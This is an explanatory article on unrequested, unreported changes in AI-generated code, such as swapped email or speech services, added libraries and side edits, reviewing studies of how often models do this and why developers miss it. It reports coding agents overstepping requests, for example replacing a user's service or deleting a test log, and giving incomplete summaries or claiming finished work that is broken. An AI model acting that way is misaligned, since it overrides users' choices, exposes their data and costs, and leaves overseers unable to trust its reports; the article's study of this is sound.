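# Unnoticed changes in AI-generated code: substituted services, libraries and behaviour

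## What a user sees of AI-generated code, and what goes unseen

AI coding systems turn a request in ordinary language into a new program or changes to an existing one. The result sometimes contains things the user never asked for, such as another company's email service in place of the one the program already used, an extra library, or a new value for an unrelated setting. A *silent modification* is a change or choice in generated code that the user did not request and the AI system did not report. Many silent modifications do no harm, and some improve the program. But a swapped service can send customer data to a company the user has never dealt with, and a user who does not read code may not find out until that company bills them.

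### From a request to a running program

In an invented example, the owner of an online bookshop notices that order confirmation emails give the wrong date to customers in other time zones. She types, "Order confirmations show the wrong date for customers abroad. Fix it." This text is the *prompt*. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, receives the prompt and some of the shop's existing code, then generates new code.

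How the new code gets into the program depends on the tool. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), a study of agent-written code after projects have accepted it, describes the older arrangement, in which assistants such as GitHub Copilot proposed code inside the programmer's editor and the programmer accepted, modified or rejected each suggestion. A *coding agent* edits files, runs commands and installs software itself over many steps, sometimes pausing to ask for permission. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are widely used examples, and the bookshop owner has an agent of this kind.

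Almost all programs rely on libraries, which are packages of ready-made code that other people publish. The bookshop's code, for example, uses libraries to encrypt passwords and lay out web pages. A *dependency* is any outside software that a program needs to run, including whatever that software needs in turn, so adding one library can bring in dozens more. The *manifest* is a file that lists the program's direct dependencies, and the *lock file* records the exact version of every dependency installed, direct or indirect.

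Some of the work happens on other companies' computers. To send an email, the shop's program passes the message over the internet to a company that delivers it, along with a secret key that identifies the shop's account. Card payments and maps usually work the same way. A *provider* is the company or project that supplies a service or library used by a program. Changing providers may take two or three lines of code, but it gives the owner a new contract, new prices and another company holding her customers' addresses.

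The next step is testing, in which small programs run parts of the code and compare the results with the expected ones. In a team, the person or agent behind a change then usually submits a *pull request*, a set of proposed changes with a written description, for colleagues to review. The last step is release, when the new version goes onto the server that customers reach. Someone working alone may do nothing after the prompt except click "accept".

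### How many people work this way

The use of coding agents has grown quickly, though surveys differ in what they count. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, that put the share of developers using AI agents at 31% in 2025 and 59% in April 2026. The 31% comes from Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), whose general question on AI tools drew more than 33,000 answers. The 59% comes from a much smaller Stack Overflow poll of 1,100 people, reported in *Agents on a leash* (2026). Most of the 28-percentage-point rise was in daily use, which went from 14% to 37%. Stack Overflow asked about agents in people's work, "development or otherwise", so an agent that sorts a manager's email would count too.

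Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) puts the use of coding agents at 66%, but this figure does not continue the earlier series because it covers a wider category. Libnanews, in *Developers*, explains that 65.9% of the 17,464 people who answered the question said they used programming assistants or agents, which includes tools that only suggest lines. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) adds that Stack Overflow reworded its question on AI use in 2026, and that respondents are volunteers who mostly hear of the survey through the company's own site, blog and mailing list. A Freie Universität Berlin questionnaire, reproduced in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), avoids this ambiguity by asking separately about AI tools of any kind and about agents that act across a codebase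 over multiple steps.

The highest figure is from JetBrains, which sells programming tools, including agents. According to its *AI Coding Agents* (2026), 90% of professional developers used coding agents at work at least weekly in May–July 2026, and 68% used them daily. JetBrains surveyed more than 15,000 people and reweighted the answers by region and familiarity with its own products, among other things. In its *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), the same respondents estimated that agents had fully written about 47% of their code in the previous month, and around 22% put the share above 80%. These are rough estimates from memory, and the averages for agent-written, AI-assisted and manual code add up to 112%, partly because people picked from broad brackets.

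*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) estimated adoption from the marks that agents leave in public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. One such mark is an agent's name beside a human author's on a saved change. Across 128,018 projects, the estimated adoption rate was 22.20% to 28.66%. This does not contradict the surveys, because it counts projects instead of people and describes a technology that was then only a few months old. By mid-2026, most developers who answered such surveys were using agents of some kind. It is hard to tell from these sources whether the true share of coding-agent users is nearer 60% or 90%.

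None of these figures covers non-developers who build software. Stack Overflow's April poll asked about no-code builders such as Lovable and Replit, which produce an application from a description, and its report says such tools have helped bring less technical users into building software. Much of what these users do is *vibe coding*, which means accepting generated code without reading it. The programmer Andrej Karpathy coined the term in February 2025. *Vibe Coding* (Fowler, 2026) reprints his post, in which he wrote "I don't read the diffs anymore" and added that this was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

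People soon stretched the term "vibe coding" to cover all programming with AI, and Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about LLMs, objected within weeks. *Vibe coding*, from OpenSSF, a foundation for the security of open-source software, excludes any code that a human reviews. Fowler proposes "agentic programming" for the case where an LLM writes all the code and a programmer still reviews it and cares about its structure. The distinction is useful here but less clear in practice, because programmers who review code vary a good deal in how closely they look. A vibe coder tries the program out and asks for changes without reading the code.

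### Three kinds of silent modification

Suppose the bookshop's agent corrects the date and, along the way, does three other things.

Suppose the shop sends its email through a provider called Heronmail. The agent rewrites the sending code to use a rival, Tidepost. The owner once opened a trial account there and left the key in the server's settings. This is a *substitution*, a silent modification that replaces a service or library the user had already chosen. The owner's prompt did not mention Heronmail, but her existing code already used it.

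The program needs time-zone data to work out a customer's local date, and the owner had no view on where to get it. The agent installs a library called zonedate. This is a *selection*, a choice that the user left open and the agent made without telling her which option it took. A selection is less objectionable than a substitution because it doesn't override a decision the user made. The owner has lost only the chance to choose, which she may not have wanted, but her program now depends on zonedate and on whoever maintains it.

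The agent also lowers the number of times the program tries to send an email from five to one. This is a *side edit*, a change to something the request did not concern. (The request did not concern the email provider either, but replacing a service or library that the user had chosen always counts as a substitution, not a side edit.) Fowler warns that asking an LLM to enhance a program can easily introduce errors in parts that should have stayed the same. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 51% said one reason they intervened was that the agent had changed more than they requested. That figure suggests that unrequested changes are common, but it reflects only the changes users caught, not how many they missed.

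An *out-of-scope action* is something a coding agent does that the user's request did not authorise, such as editing a file, running a command that deletes data, or opening a file that holds passwords. Wu and colleagues point out that actions like the last two can leave no trace in the resulting code.

A change is "silent" if the user was not told about it, whatever the model intended. The agent might have moved the shop to Tidepost because Tidepost appeared more often in the model's training data, because it misread the code, or because Heronmail's library clashed with something else and replacing it was a sensible repair. The owner is equally uninformed in each case. A deliberate swap is not silent if the agent announces it plainly. A vague description such as "improved email sending" does not count as an announcement, because it would not tell the owner that her customers' addresses now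 go to another company.

A single swap could be an accident, so finding a pattern requires looking at many responses. *Provider bias* is a model's systematic preference for particular providers' services, and it can appear when the model selects a service as well as when it substitutes one. The *modification ratio* measures substitutions as the share of responses in which a model replaced the service in the user's code with another provider's.

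*Vertical integration bias*, a narrower term, is how much more often a model picks its own company's or partner's services than unaffiliated models do on the same tasks. If a model chooses its own company's cloud storage in 40% of tasks and unaffiliated models choose it in 25%, the bias is 15 percentage points. The comparison is needed because the storage may suit the tasks, in which case the other models would tend to pick it too.

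### Five places where a change can show

A change in generated code can appear in the agent's summary, the diff, the manifest and lock file, the test results, or the running program. The bookshop owner's request involves all five.

The user sees the summary first, and for a vibe coder it may be the only text worth reading. It reads, "Fixed the time zone in order confirmations. All tests pass." Both statements are true, but neither mentions Tidepost, zonedate or the retries, which makes the three changes silent. In a team, a pull request description serves the same purpose and can have the same gaps. Summaries are also sometimes wrong about the work the user did ask for. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of respondents said they often met agents that reported being finished when parts were missing or broken.

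The *diff* is the line-by-line display of what an edit added to and removed from the code. A minus sign marks a removed line and a plus sign an added one. For the bookshop it would look roughly like this:

```
- from heronmail import send
+ from tidepost import send
+ from zonedate import local_date

- MAX_ATTEMPTS = 5
+ MAX_ATTEMPTS = 1

- date = order.time.date()
+ date = local_date(order.time, customer.timezone)
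```

This diff shows all three silent modifications, and because it is only seven lines long, anyone who knows what to look for can spot them easily. Real diffs can run to hundreds or thousands of lines, and Robbes and colleagues found that changes made with an agent's help are larger than those made by human developers alone. The diff also covers only the files under comparison, so it would not show that the agent had opened the settings file and found the old Tidepost key.

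The manifest is much shorter. In it, heronmail is gone and tidepost and zonedate have been added, and even someone who cannot program could notice that a familiar name is missing. The lock file also lists the packages that the new libraries depend on, perhaps nine that the owner has never heard of. Neither file shows the retries, because these files list dependencies and the retries are a setting. If the agent had written code to contact Tidepost directly, without Tidepost's library, and left the old library in place, neither file would have shown the new provider either.

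The tests all pass. They check the wording and date of the confirmation, but they use a stand-in for the sending step because sending real email on every test run would cost money and annoy people. The stand-in behaves the same whichever provider the shop uses. Nobody wrote a test for the number of sending attempts. Tests reveal a change only in behaviour that someone thought to check beforehand.

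The owner's remaining chance to notice the changes is in the running program. From the day of release, the server connects to Tidepost's address instead of Heronmail's, which a log of network connections would show if anyone kept one. Confirmations may arrive a little faster or slower than before. At the end of the month, Heronmail's invoice is lower and Tidepost charges the card from the old trial, which is probably how the owner discovers the substitution. She may never notice zonedate unless it breaks. The change to retries stays hidden as long as email delivery works. When Tidepost has a brief fault, the program tries each message once and gives up, so some customers get no confirmation. She will probably suspect Tidepost, since the line that changed five attempts to one was added months earlier, during work on a request about dates.

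## A debugging request that replaced a speech recognition service

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) report a real case in *The Invisible Hand* that closely resembles the invented example of the bookshop's switch of email provider. One of them was writing a Python program to control household devices by voice. The program used Dragonfly, an open-source framework that connects voice commands to a speech recogniser such as Windows Speech Recognition or Nuance's Dragon. The researcher's organisation already supported both, so speech recognition added no cost.

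The program was missing several lines, including the one that loaded the commands for the lights. The researcher pasted the code into Gemini-1.5-Flash, a Google model, and asked it to "review and debug" the program. Gemini rewrote the classes and functions and replaced Dragonfly with Google Speech Recognition. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, received the same prompt, added the missing lines and kept Dragonfly, so the repair did not require a new service.

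Zhang and colleagues call Google's service paid, but Gemini's code may have used it for free. The code imported speech_recognition, a free library that can pass audio to any of several recognisers. One of its functions, recognize_google, needs no account because the library includes a key to Google's service. According to the library's page, SpeechRecognition, that key should be used only for personal or testing purposes, and according to the function's documentation, *recognize_google*, Google may revoke it at any time. Google's commercial cloud service is a separate option that needs another library. If Gemini's code called recognize_google, as another example in the paper does, the program would have cost nothing at first but might later have stopped working without notice. With either service, recordings from the user's home would go to Google.

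The swap is visible in the import lines at the top of the new code. But a chat reply like this one contains a complete new program without a diff, and in the paper's illustration both models introduce their code with little more than "Here is the revised code." The user's best warning might come from running the program. If speech_recognition is not installed, the program stops with an error that names the missing library, and the user has to install it by hand. A coding agent would probably install the library itself and continue.

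The prompt may have encouraged the rewrite. It did not mention Dragonfly, and its description of the existing code begins "Create a program that listens for specific voice commands", which reads like a request for a new program. Still, the code showed which framework the user had chosen.

### How the study counted replaced services

To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues built a set of 17,014 prompts. The prompts cover 30 scenarios, such as speech recognition, payment processing and cloud hosting, divided into 145 specific requirements, such as transcribing meetings or charging customers every month. For each scenario, the researchers collected at least five services from different providers. They counted free libraries as services, as well as companies' paid products.

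The prompts set six kinds of task, chosen with the help of a questionnaire that 39 developers answered. One task is to write a new program, with no code supplied. The other five come with Python code that already uses a particular service, and ask the model to do one of the following:

- fix a bug
- translate the code into Java, another programming language
- add unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately
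- add a feature
- remove dead code, meaning code that has no effect

The researchers sent the prompts to seven models that were current in 2024: OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V2.5 and Alibaba's Qwen-Plus. Each model answered every new-program prompt 20 times and every other prompt five times. This produced 610,715 responses, of which 19,632 contained no usable code, mostly because of content filters. The study uses the remaining 591,083.

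A labelling program then searched each response for names that indicate a particular service. For example, it counted code that imports the dragonfly library as using Dragonfly, and code with a web address containing "amazonaws" as using Amazon. Where nothing matched, GPT-4o identified the service and the company, and the program added the new names to its list. Two of the researchers checked 10,000 random labels and reported no errors. They each spent about 70 hours, or roughly 25 seconds per label, which is probably enough to see which service a short piece of code uses.

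So the counts of services are likely to be accurate, but it is less certain that every replacement was silent. The labels depend only on the code, and Zhang and colleagues do not describe any check of the explanations that came with it. Some responses may have told the user that the service had changed, and those would not count as substitutions.

### Which providers the models chose for new programs

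For the new programs, Zhang and colleagues measured how heavily each model relied on a few providers. They used the *Gini index*, which economists use to describe inequality of income:

$$G = \frac{(1-n)\,x_1 + (3-n)\,x_2 + \dots + (n-1)\,x_n}{n\,(x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n)}$$

Here *n* is the number of providers that appeared in any model's responses for the scenario, and *x<sub>i</sub>* is the number of responses that used provider *i*. Providers are ordered from least to most used.

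Suppose a model writes 20 programs that send email, and uses four providers 1, 2, 3 and 14 times. The multipliers for these counts are −3, −1, 1 and 3. The numerator is −3 − 2 + 3 + 42 = 40, the denominator is 4 × 20 = 80, and the index is 0.5. If the model used each provider five times, the index would be 0. If it used one provider all 20 times, the index would be 60/80, or 0.75.

The 0.75 is the highest possible value with four providers. With *n* providers, the maximum is (*n* − 1)/*n*, and not 1, as the paper's appendix states. This affects comparisons between scenarios, because a model that always picks the same provider scores 0.75 with four providers and 0.95 with twenty.

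The median index across models and scenarios was high, at 0.80. With five providers, a model could reach 0.80 only by using the same one every time. The seven models had similar averages, ranging from 0.77 for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 0.82 for DeepSeek-V2.5.

Speech recognition had the most uneven choice of providers, with an average index of 0.91. More than 78.70% of the speech recognition programs used Google. For DeepSeek-V2.5, the share was 98.60% and the index was 0.94. The choices were more even for authentication (0.66) and file storage (0.69), where no provider was used in more than half of the programs. All the prompts for new programs specified "open-source services", but Google Speech Recognition is proprietary, as Zhang and colleagues point out. The models therefore seem not to have followed part of the request, although the researchers used the same phrase for commercial products elsewhere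 in the study.

A high index does not necessarily mean that users are worse off. In the email marketing scenario, GPT-4o scored 0.85 and Llama 3.1 scored 0.55, mainly because 80.40% of GPT-4o's programs used SMTP, the standard method of sending email. SMTP works with almost any email company, so users can change provider more easily than with a program written for one company's service.

### How often the models replaced a service

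The modification ratio covers the five tasks that came with code. It divides the number of replacements (*N<sub>m</sub>*) by the number of responses (*N*):

$$MR = \frac{N_m}{N} \times 100\%$$

Zhang and colleagues counted 11,582 replacements in 571,057 responses, and the average ratio across the seven models was 2.00%. The ratio ranged from 1.40% for DeepSeek-V2.5 and Llama 3.1 to 3.90% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

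The kind of task made a large difference. Models replaced services most often when translating code into Java or fixing bugs, and least often when adding tests or features, where the ratio was only 0.30%. The explanation Zhang and colleagues give is that translation and debugging often lead a model to restructure the whole program, whereas a new test or feature can go alongside the existing code. The counts that Zhang and colleagues give for each model show how the two most affected tasks contributed:

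| Model | Replacements | Share from translation | Share from debugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1,496 | 55.61% | 15.57% |
| GPT-4o | 1,798 | 45.22% | 24.30% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3,263 | 28.04% | 60.04% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 1,149 | 71.89% | 7.31% |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 1,526 | 58.32% | 35.12% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1,184 | 68.33% | 11.74% |
| Qwen-Plus | 1,166 | 77.44% | 7.38% |

By these figures, translation accounted for about 52% of all replacements and debugging for about 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone made more than half of the debugging replacements, which is why its overall ratio is so far above the other models'.

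The translation cases are the hardest to interpret. Someone who translates a program from Python to Java expects every line to change, and may expect some libraries to change too. Zhang and colleagues checked that the services in their starting code also support Java, so the models could have kept them. But two of the most common replacements in translation were Apache and Spring, which both supply widely used Java software, and a Java programmer might well have chosen them too. The debugging cases are closer to what happened with Dragonfly.

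The ratio also varied with the program's purpose, from 0.10% for container orchestration (running packaged programs across many servers) to 12.10% for data visualisation. It varied just as widely between providers. Models replaced the services of Vercel, a web hosting company, in 16.00% of cases and those of Nuance, the provider that the study assigns to Dragonfly, in 9.70%. They never replaced Twilio, which sends text messages, or MongoDB, a database, although each appeared in more than 4,000 cases.

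### What 2% means over fifty requests

Even at a ratio of 2%, people who program with AI may well encounter a replacement, because they make many requests. If each request has a 2% chance of a replacement, the chance of making 50 requests without one is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. That leaves about a 64% chance of at least one replacement.

The chance over 50 requests is about 51% at Llama 3.1's rate of 1.40% and about 86% at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of 3.90%. For someone who only asks for new tests or features, the rate is 0.30% and the chance is about 14%.

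These calculations assume that a replacement in one request does not change the chance of a replacement in the next. That is unlikely for someone who works on the same program every day. A MongoDB user might never see a replacement, while a Vercel user might see several a month. Suppose one user in eight faces a 16% risk on every request and the other seven face none. The average risk is still 2%, but over 50 requests only about 12.5% of users would see a replacement, and they would see about eight each.

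The study has some evidence of this kind of clustering. For a later experiment, Zhang and colleagues picked 200 prompts that came with code, and tried to make half of them ones that had triggered replacements. The ratio in this group was 25% to 39%, depending on the model. If replacements had occurred at random, prompts that had triggered one would rarely have triggered another, and the ratio would have been much lower. The 64% figure is therefore best read as an upper estimate for a typical user who faces the average rate.

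The experiment itself tested whether different instructions would help, and telling the models to keep the service made replacements rarer without eliminating them.

### Do the replacements show a preference?

Zhang and colleagues regard both measures as signs of provider bias, but the evidence for this is better in new programs than in existing code. If a model replaced services because of a bias toward certain providers, it should switch to the same providers it chooses when writing new programs. The researchers compared the two sets of providers and found no significant correlation.

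In the 15 scenarios where Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer a service, most of the models chose Amazon more often than the other two for new programs. Yet only 2.10% of replacements in existing code went to Amazon. Google was the most common replacement, at only 14.90%. The models switched to more than 100 different providers in those 15 scenarios.

Models replaced Microsoft's services more often than any other provider's, and these made up 11.50% of the replacements. Zhang and colleagues see this as discrimination against Microsoft, but it may reflect how often Microsoft's services appeared in the starting code. Microsoft has services in 18 of the 30 scenarios. If every scenario had five services, and one of the five was Microsoft's in those 18, Microsoft would account for 12% of the starting programs, close to its share of the replacements. This estimate is rough because some scenarios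 probably had more than five services. The evidence of bias against Microsoft is stronger in new programs, where models used its services less than 8% of the time in the scenarios that all three companies serve.

Some replacements also moved the user away from a large company. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the ratio for data visualisation is high because models may swap a paid service for a simpler program that uses free Python libraries. They give an example from image processing, in which GPT-4o had to remove dead code from a program that compresses images. The program sent each image to Google Cloud, which returned a score for the main colour. The program used that score to set the image quality and compressed the image with a free Python library. GPT-4o removed the call to Google and kept the free library.

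Zhang and colleagues object that the change went beyond the request and that Google's service is better suited to large amounts of data. The model should have told the user. But a good programmer might have suggested the same change. The call used a colour score to set image quality, which is a strange method, and it overrode whatever quality the user had asked for. Without it, the program would have been simpler and cheaper, and would no longer have sent users' pictures to another company.

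Another of the paper's examples may not be a replacement. GPT-3.5-Turbo received a program that used Microsoft's service to read out replies to customers, with a request to add live translation. The answer, as printed, is a short function that translates text with Google Cloud and contains no speech code. If the user pasted this function into the existing program, it would add Google's service and leave Microsoft's in place. The model would then have selected a service rather than substituted one, since the user had not said which translation service to use. The labelling method cannot distinguish the two cases because it records only the services in the code that the model returns. Such cases are probably a small part of the total, because few replacements came from requests for new features.

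In the clearest example besides Dragonfly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received a program that used IBM's translation service and failed because one line was missing. Instead of restoring the line, Claude wrote a new program that used Google for both translation and speech recognition. An IBM customer would have had no use for it. Even here, the prompt may have contributed to the change. It described an application that "listens to user input", but the code it came with only accepted typed text. Claude's program accepted speech, so it matched the description better than the original did.

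Mismatches like this result from how the researchers produced the starting code. GPT-4o was told to write code that used a particular provider's service for a particular purpose, and then checked that the result was Python and used that service. To create bugs, the researchers' software removed lines and variables at random. The researchers did not run any of the code, because most of the paid services require an account. In the image compression example, the loop added as dead code refers to a list that the printed program never defines, so the program would have crashed before it compressed anything.

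This makes it hard to tell how many of the replacements were reasonable repairs. GPT-4o may have written calls to functions that do not exist, or used a service for something it does not do well, and a model that noticed might have replaced the service for that reason. The study also did not require the replacement code to work. A real project would give a model more signs of what the user wants, such as a manifest that lists the service's library or other files that use it, so real users might see fewer replacements than the study found. They might also see more, because real programs are longer and messier than these.

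Despite these caveats, models from several companies did sometimes, when the request did not call for it, replace a service that the user's code already used. The 2% average is a fair estimate of how often this happened with the study's prompts, but weak evidence that a preference for certain providers caused it.

### Market share and other possible causes

Popularity is an obvious explanation for the models' clear favourites in the new programs. Models learn to write code from large collections of existing code, where a provider with many customers tends to appear more often. If popularity is the reason, the models' choices should roughly follow market share.

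Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 market report by Hava that gives Amazon 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft's Azure 23%. In the programs the seven models wrote for cloud hosting, Amazon's share was over 30%, close to its share of the market, but Azure's was only 2%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that something besides popularity must affect the models' choices, such as how companies collect and process the training data.

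That conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison cannot identify the other cause. Market share is a poor measure of the number of examples in the training data, which nobody outside the companies can count. The study's new programs were all in Python, and the researchers point out that many of Microsoft's customers may use other languages, such as its own C#. Azure could therefore have 23% of the market but a much smaller share of the public Python code that a model learns from. The request for "open-source services" could also have affected the result.

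Models might also favour the tools they use most successfully. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, which covered thousands of programming tasks and hundreds of tasks that involve choosing a framework, found that AI assistants performed substantially better with mainstream languages and frameworks. If a model writes working code more often with one provider's library, there is a practical reason to choose it. This could still harm smaller providers, whose customers would get worse code, but it is a different problem from favouring a provider regardless of quality. Zhang and colleagues did not measure quality, so their results cannot distinguish between the two.

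The researchers tested whether the models' choices in code matched their stated preferences by asking each model to rank a list of providers for a task. The ranking had a significant positive correlation with what the model used in its programs in only 8.10% of the comparisons. GPT-3.5-Turbo, for example, ranked 18 different providers first across the 30 scenarios, but only 11 were its most frequent choice in code. So a model may recommend one provider when a user asks and use a different one in a program.

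More capable models did not clearly make fewer replacements. Zhang and colleagues ranked six of the seven models by coding ability and compared this with the number of replacements each one made. The correlation was 0.49, so the stronger models tended to make more replacements. With only six models, however, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so this result could easily be chance. It does not show whether the problem would disappear as models improved.

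### Newer models

These results describe the AI systems of 2024. Newer models have since surpassed all seven, and people use them differently. In the study, each model received a piece of code and returned a new version in a single reply. A coding agent usually edits particular lines in existing files, which may make it less likely to rewrite a whole program to fix one bug. But an agent can also install a new library and adjust the rest of the project to fit, so that a replacement works the first time and attracts less attention.

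No published study appears to have repeated the modification ratio measurement on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest later work, *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026), studies whether models favour their own company's services. It examines which services a model selects, not how often the model replaces an existing one.

A recent experiment on a related problem suggests that newer agents sometimes rewrite existing code without being asked. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, gave two agents 40 small Python projects and asked them to add a feature to each. Every project included an instruction file, which tells an agent how to work on the code, but the file was out of date and contradicted the existing code. In 20 of 80 runs, OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol rewrote existing code to match the old instructions.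 These runs removed a median of 198 lines, and in 17 of them the project's original tests failed afterward. Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not rewrite existing code in any of its 80 runs.

The 25% rate for Codex CLI is not comparable with the 2% from 2024, because Xu and Wu deliberately gave the agents instructions that conflicted with the code, and they studied coding conventions, such as how a program reports errors, instead of providers. But their experiment shows that a 2026 agent can make large changes to working code when asked only for a new feature, which was one of the safest kinds of request in the earlier study. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict with the code in only 2 of its 80 final replies.

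## Why developers accept code they have not checked

A substitute service reaches a real program only if the user accepts the new code. Zhang and colleagues tested whether people would accept it in a small study, which they ran alongside their count of replacements. All 50 volunteers reported at least two years of research or software development experience in computer science or AI, so they should have been able to read the code.

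### A vote on code with replaced services

Each volunteer saw two prompts and the models' responses to them, drawn at random from the cases in which a model had replaced a service. The researchers apparently did not tell the volunteers about the replacements at this stage. The volunteers voted on whether each response followed the prompt and was acceptable, and 87% of the votes were favourable.

The researchers then showed all the volunteers Gemini's rewrite of the Dragonfly program and pointed out the switch to Google. This time, 66% thought the change was unnecessary, 60% said it undermined the user's right to choose and 46% said it made the experience worse.

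Zhang and colleagues conclude that careless developers "can hardly notice the service modification". They also describe 87% of participants as "unable to directly notice" the change, but the 87% is a share of votes, and the volunteers voted on whether a response was acceptable, not on what they had noticed. Someone could have seen that the program now used Google and still approved it because it did what the prompt asked. Since translation into Java produced the most replacements, many of the sampled responses were probably translations, where a new library is less surprising.

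The paper also describes no comparison between the 87% acceptance rate and the rate for responses that kept the original service, so it is unclear how much a replacement affects people's judgement. If they accept 90% of responses that kept the service, a replacement has little effect, either because they miss it or because they don't mind. If they accept 99%, a replacement raises the rejection rate from 1% to 13%, which would mean that some people notice and object.

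The volunteers were not reviewing their own code. They had no account with the original provider and no budget to protect, so they had less reason to object than a real owner would. But they had been asked to judge the response, so they may have looked at it more closely than someone hurrying to fix a bug. The true acceptance rate could therefore be higher or lower than 87%.

The answers about Dragonfly are better evidence that people mind having a service replaced, although they concern a single case, which the paper presents as a switch from a free service to a paid one. The study cannot establish how many volunteers accepted a change they later said undermined the user's choice, because its two parts used different responses. If both parts had used the same responses, the figure would have been at least 47% (87 + 60 − 100). The study does show that people with programming experience often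 approve code with a replaced service, and that many of them dislike such a replacement once they know about it.

### What developers say they check

The survey by Wu and colleagues asked people about habits in their own work. In August and September 2026, the researchers recruited 124 users of coding agents through social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and another 79 through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. They received 583 submissions and discarded 251 because the respondents finished too quickly. Almost two-thirds of the final 203 lived in the United States, and half used agents every day. The sample is not representative of developers, and the answers depend on the respondents' memory and honesty.

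Just over half of the respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Of these, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents, a difference that could be due to chance. Reading code carefully therefore does not seem to make people much more careful about what an agent does while writing it. The action that respondents most often approved without close review was access to the internet, outside services or connected tools (36%). Wu and colleagues point out that skipping close review can be reasonable when an action is familiar or carries little risk.

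Developers also found the code difficult to review. In the survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents produce, 55% found large or multi-file changes hard to review, and 51% had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible. A replaced service is especially hard to spot in review because the new code may contain no errors. Half the respondents admitted that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

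Among respondents who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about a security problem is unlikely to make anyone careless, but warnings alone are evidently not enough to make people review actions closely.

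Other developers say they are more thorough. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites an earlier study in which 75% of participants said they read every line of AI-generated code. That study may have involved different kinds of work or smaller amounts of code. People may also overstate how carefully they read, which is a reason for researchers to observe them at work.

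### What developers read when someone is watching

Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Tools*, observed 19 Microsoft developers who used a coding agent to work on open-source projects they had contributed to before. The agent, part of the code editor Cursor, ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that replaced services most often in the study by Zhang and colleagues. In sessions of about an hour, the developers sent 269 prompts and worked on 33 bugs, feature requests and other open issues.

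About half of the prompts did not ask for a code change. Some asked how the existing code worked or told the agent to run tests. The agent changed the code anyway after 38% of these prompts, or about 50. One developer was pleased that it had "anticipated what I wanted to do", while another had to reject the change and send a second prompt telling the agent to make only the change requested.

The 38% measures how often the agent went beyond the request, not how often it did so silently. Cursor displayed its edits as proposed changes that the developer could accept or reject, but its actions outside the code were harder to undo. In one session, the agent ran unrequested tests that deleted the test log the developer was reading.

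Kumar and colleagues also recorded what the developers read. The developers followed the agent's work live during 95% of the responses that changed code. Afterwards, they looked at the diff for 67% of these responses and at the agent's written explanation for 31%. They looked at both for 23%, so they looked at neither for about 25%. They rejected only 10% of the changes. The three developers who had used Cursor before read explanations less often, for 18% of the responses that changed code.

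This suggests that users would often not read a plain statement such as "I replaced Heronmail with Tidepost" if it appeared only in the agent's explanation.

Developers probably check less in everyday work than they did in this study, where they worked on projects they knew and thought aloud while a researcher watched. Most were also new to coding agents and may have been curious about what the tool was doing. The sample was small, and everyone worked for a company that promotes AI tools. The agent dates from early 2025, so the 38% may not apply to current ones.

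### A working program looks finished

When people check generated code, they usually start with whether it does what they asked. The bookshop owner places a test order, sees the correct date in the confirmation email, and moves on. Her test is sensible, but it cannot show that a different company delivered the email.

Professional developers also accept code they have not checked. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which developers struggled to review unfamiliar code from agents and sometimes took passing tests as evidence that it was correct. People who do read the code may miss details such as a new import line. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) cites research showing that reviewers of AI-generated code tend to scan its overall structure instead of examining how each part works.

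*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking it or looking for other evidence. An experiment by Perry and colleagues, from before coding agents were common, found a related problem with security. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, yet were more likely to believe that their code was secure. A program can run perfectly well with a security hole, as it can with a replaced service. But the experiment did not involve replaced services, so it supports automation bias as an explanation only by analogy.

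Reliable tools can make the problem worse because the less often a system fails, the less practice people get at catching its failures, a point Wu and colleagues take from Bainbridge's *Ironies of automation*. At the average rate Zhang and colleagues measured, someone who checked every response for a replaced service would find none in about 98 of every 100, and few people would keep checking for long.

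### More code than people have time to read

Even a careful reader has limited time. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that each prompt led to an average of around 10 actions and 2,400 words of output. Reading that much would take ten minutes at 240 words a minute, a normal speed for prose, and code is slower to read. A typical session has about four prompts, so reading all the output would take about 40 minutes even at prose speed.

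Experts are best able to judge the output, but they also receive the most of it. In sessions where the user seemed to be an expert in the task, each prompt produced about 3,200 words, compared with 600 for novices.

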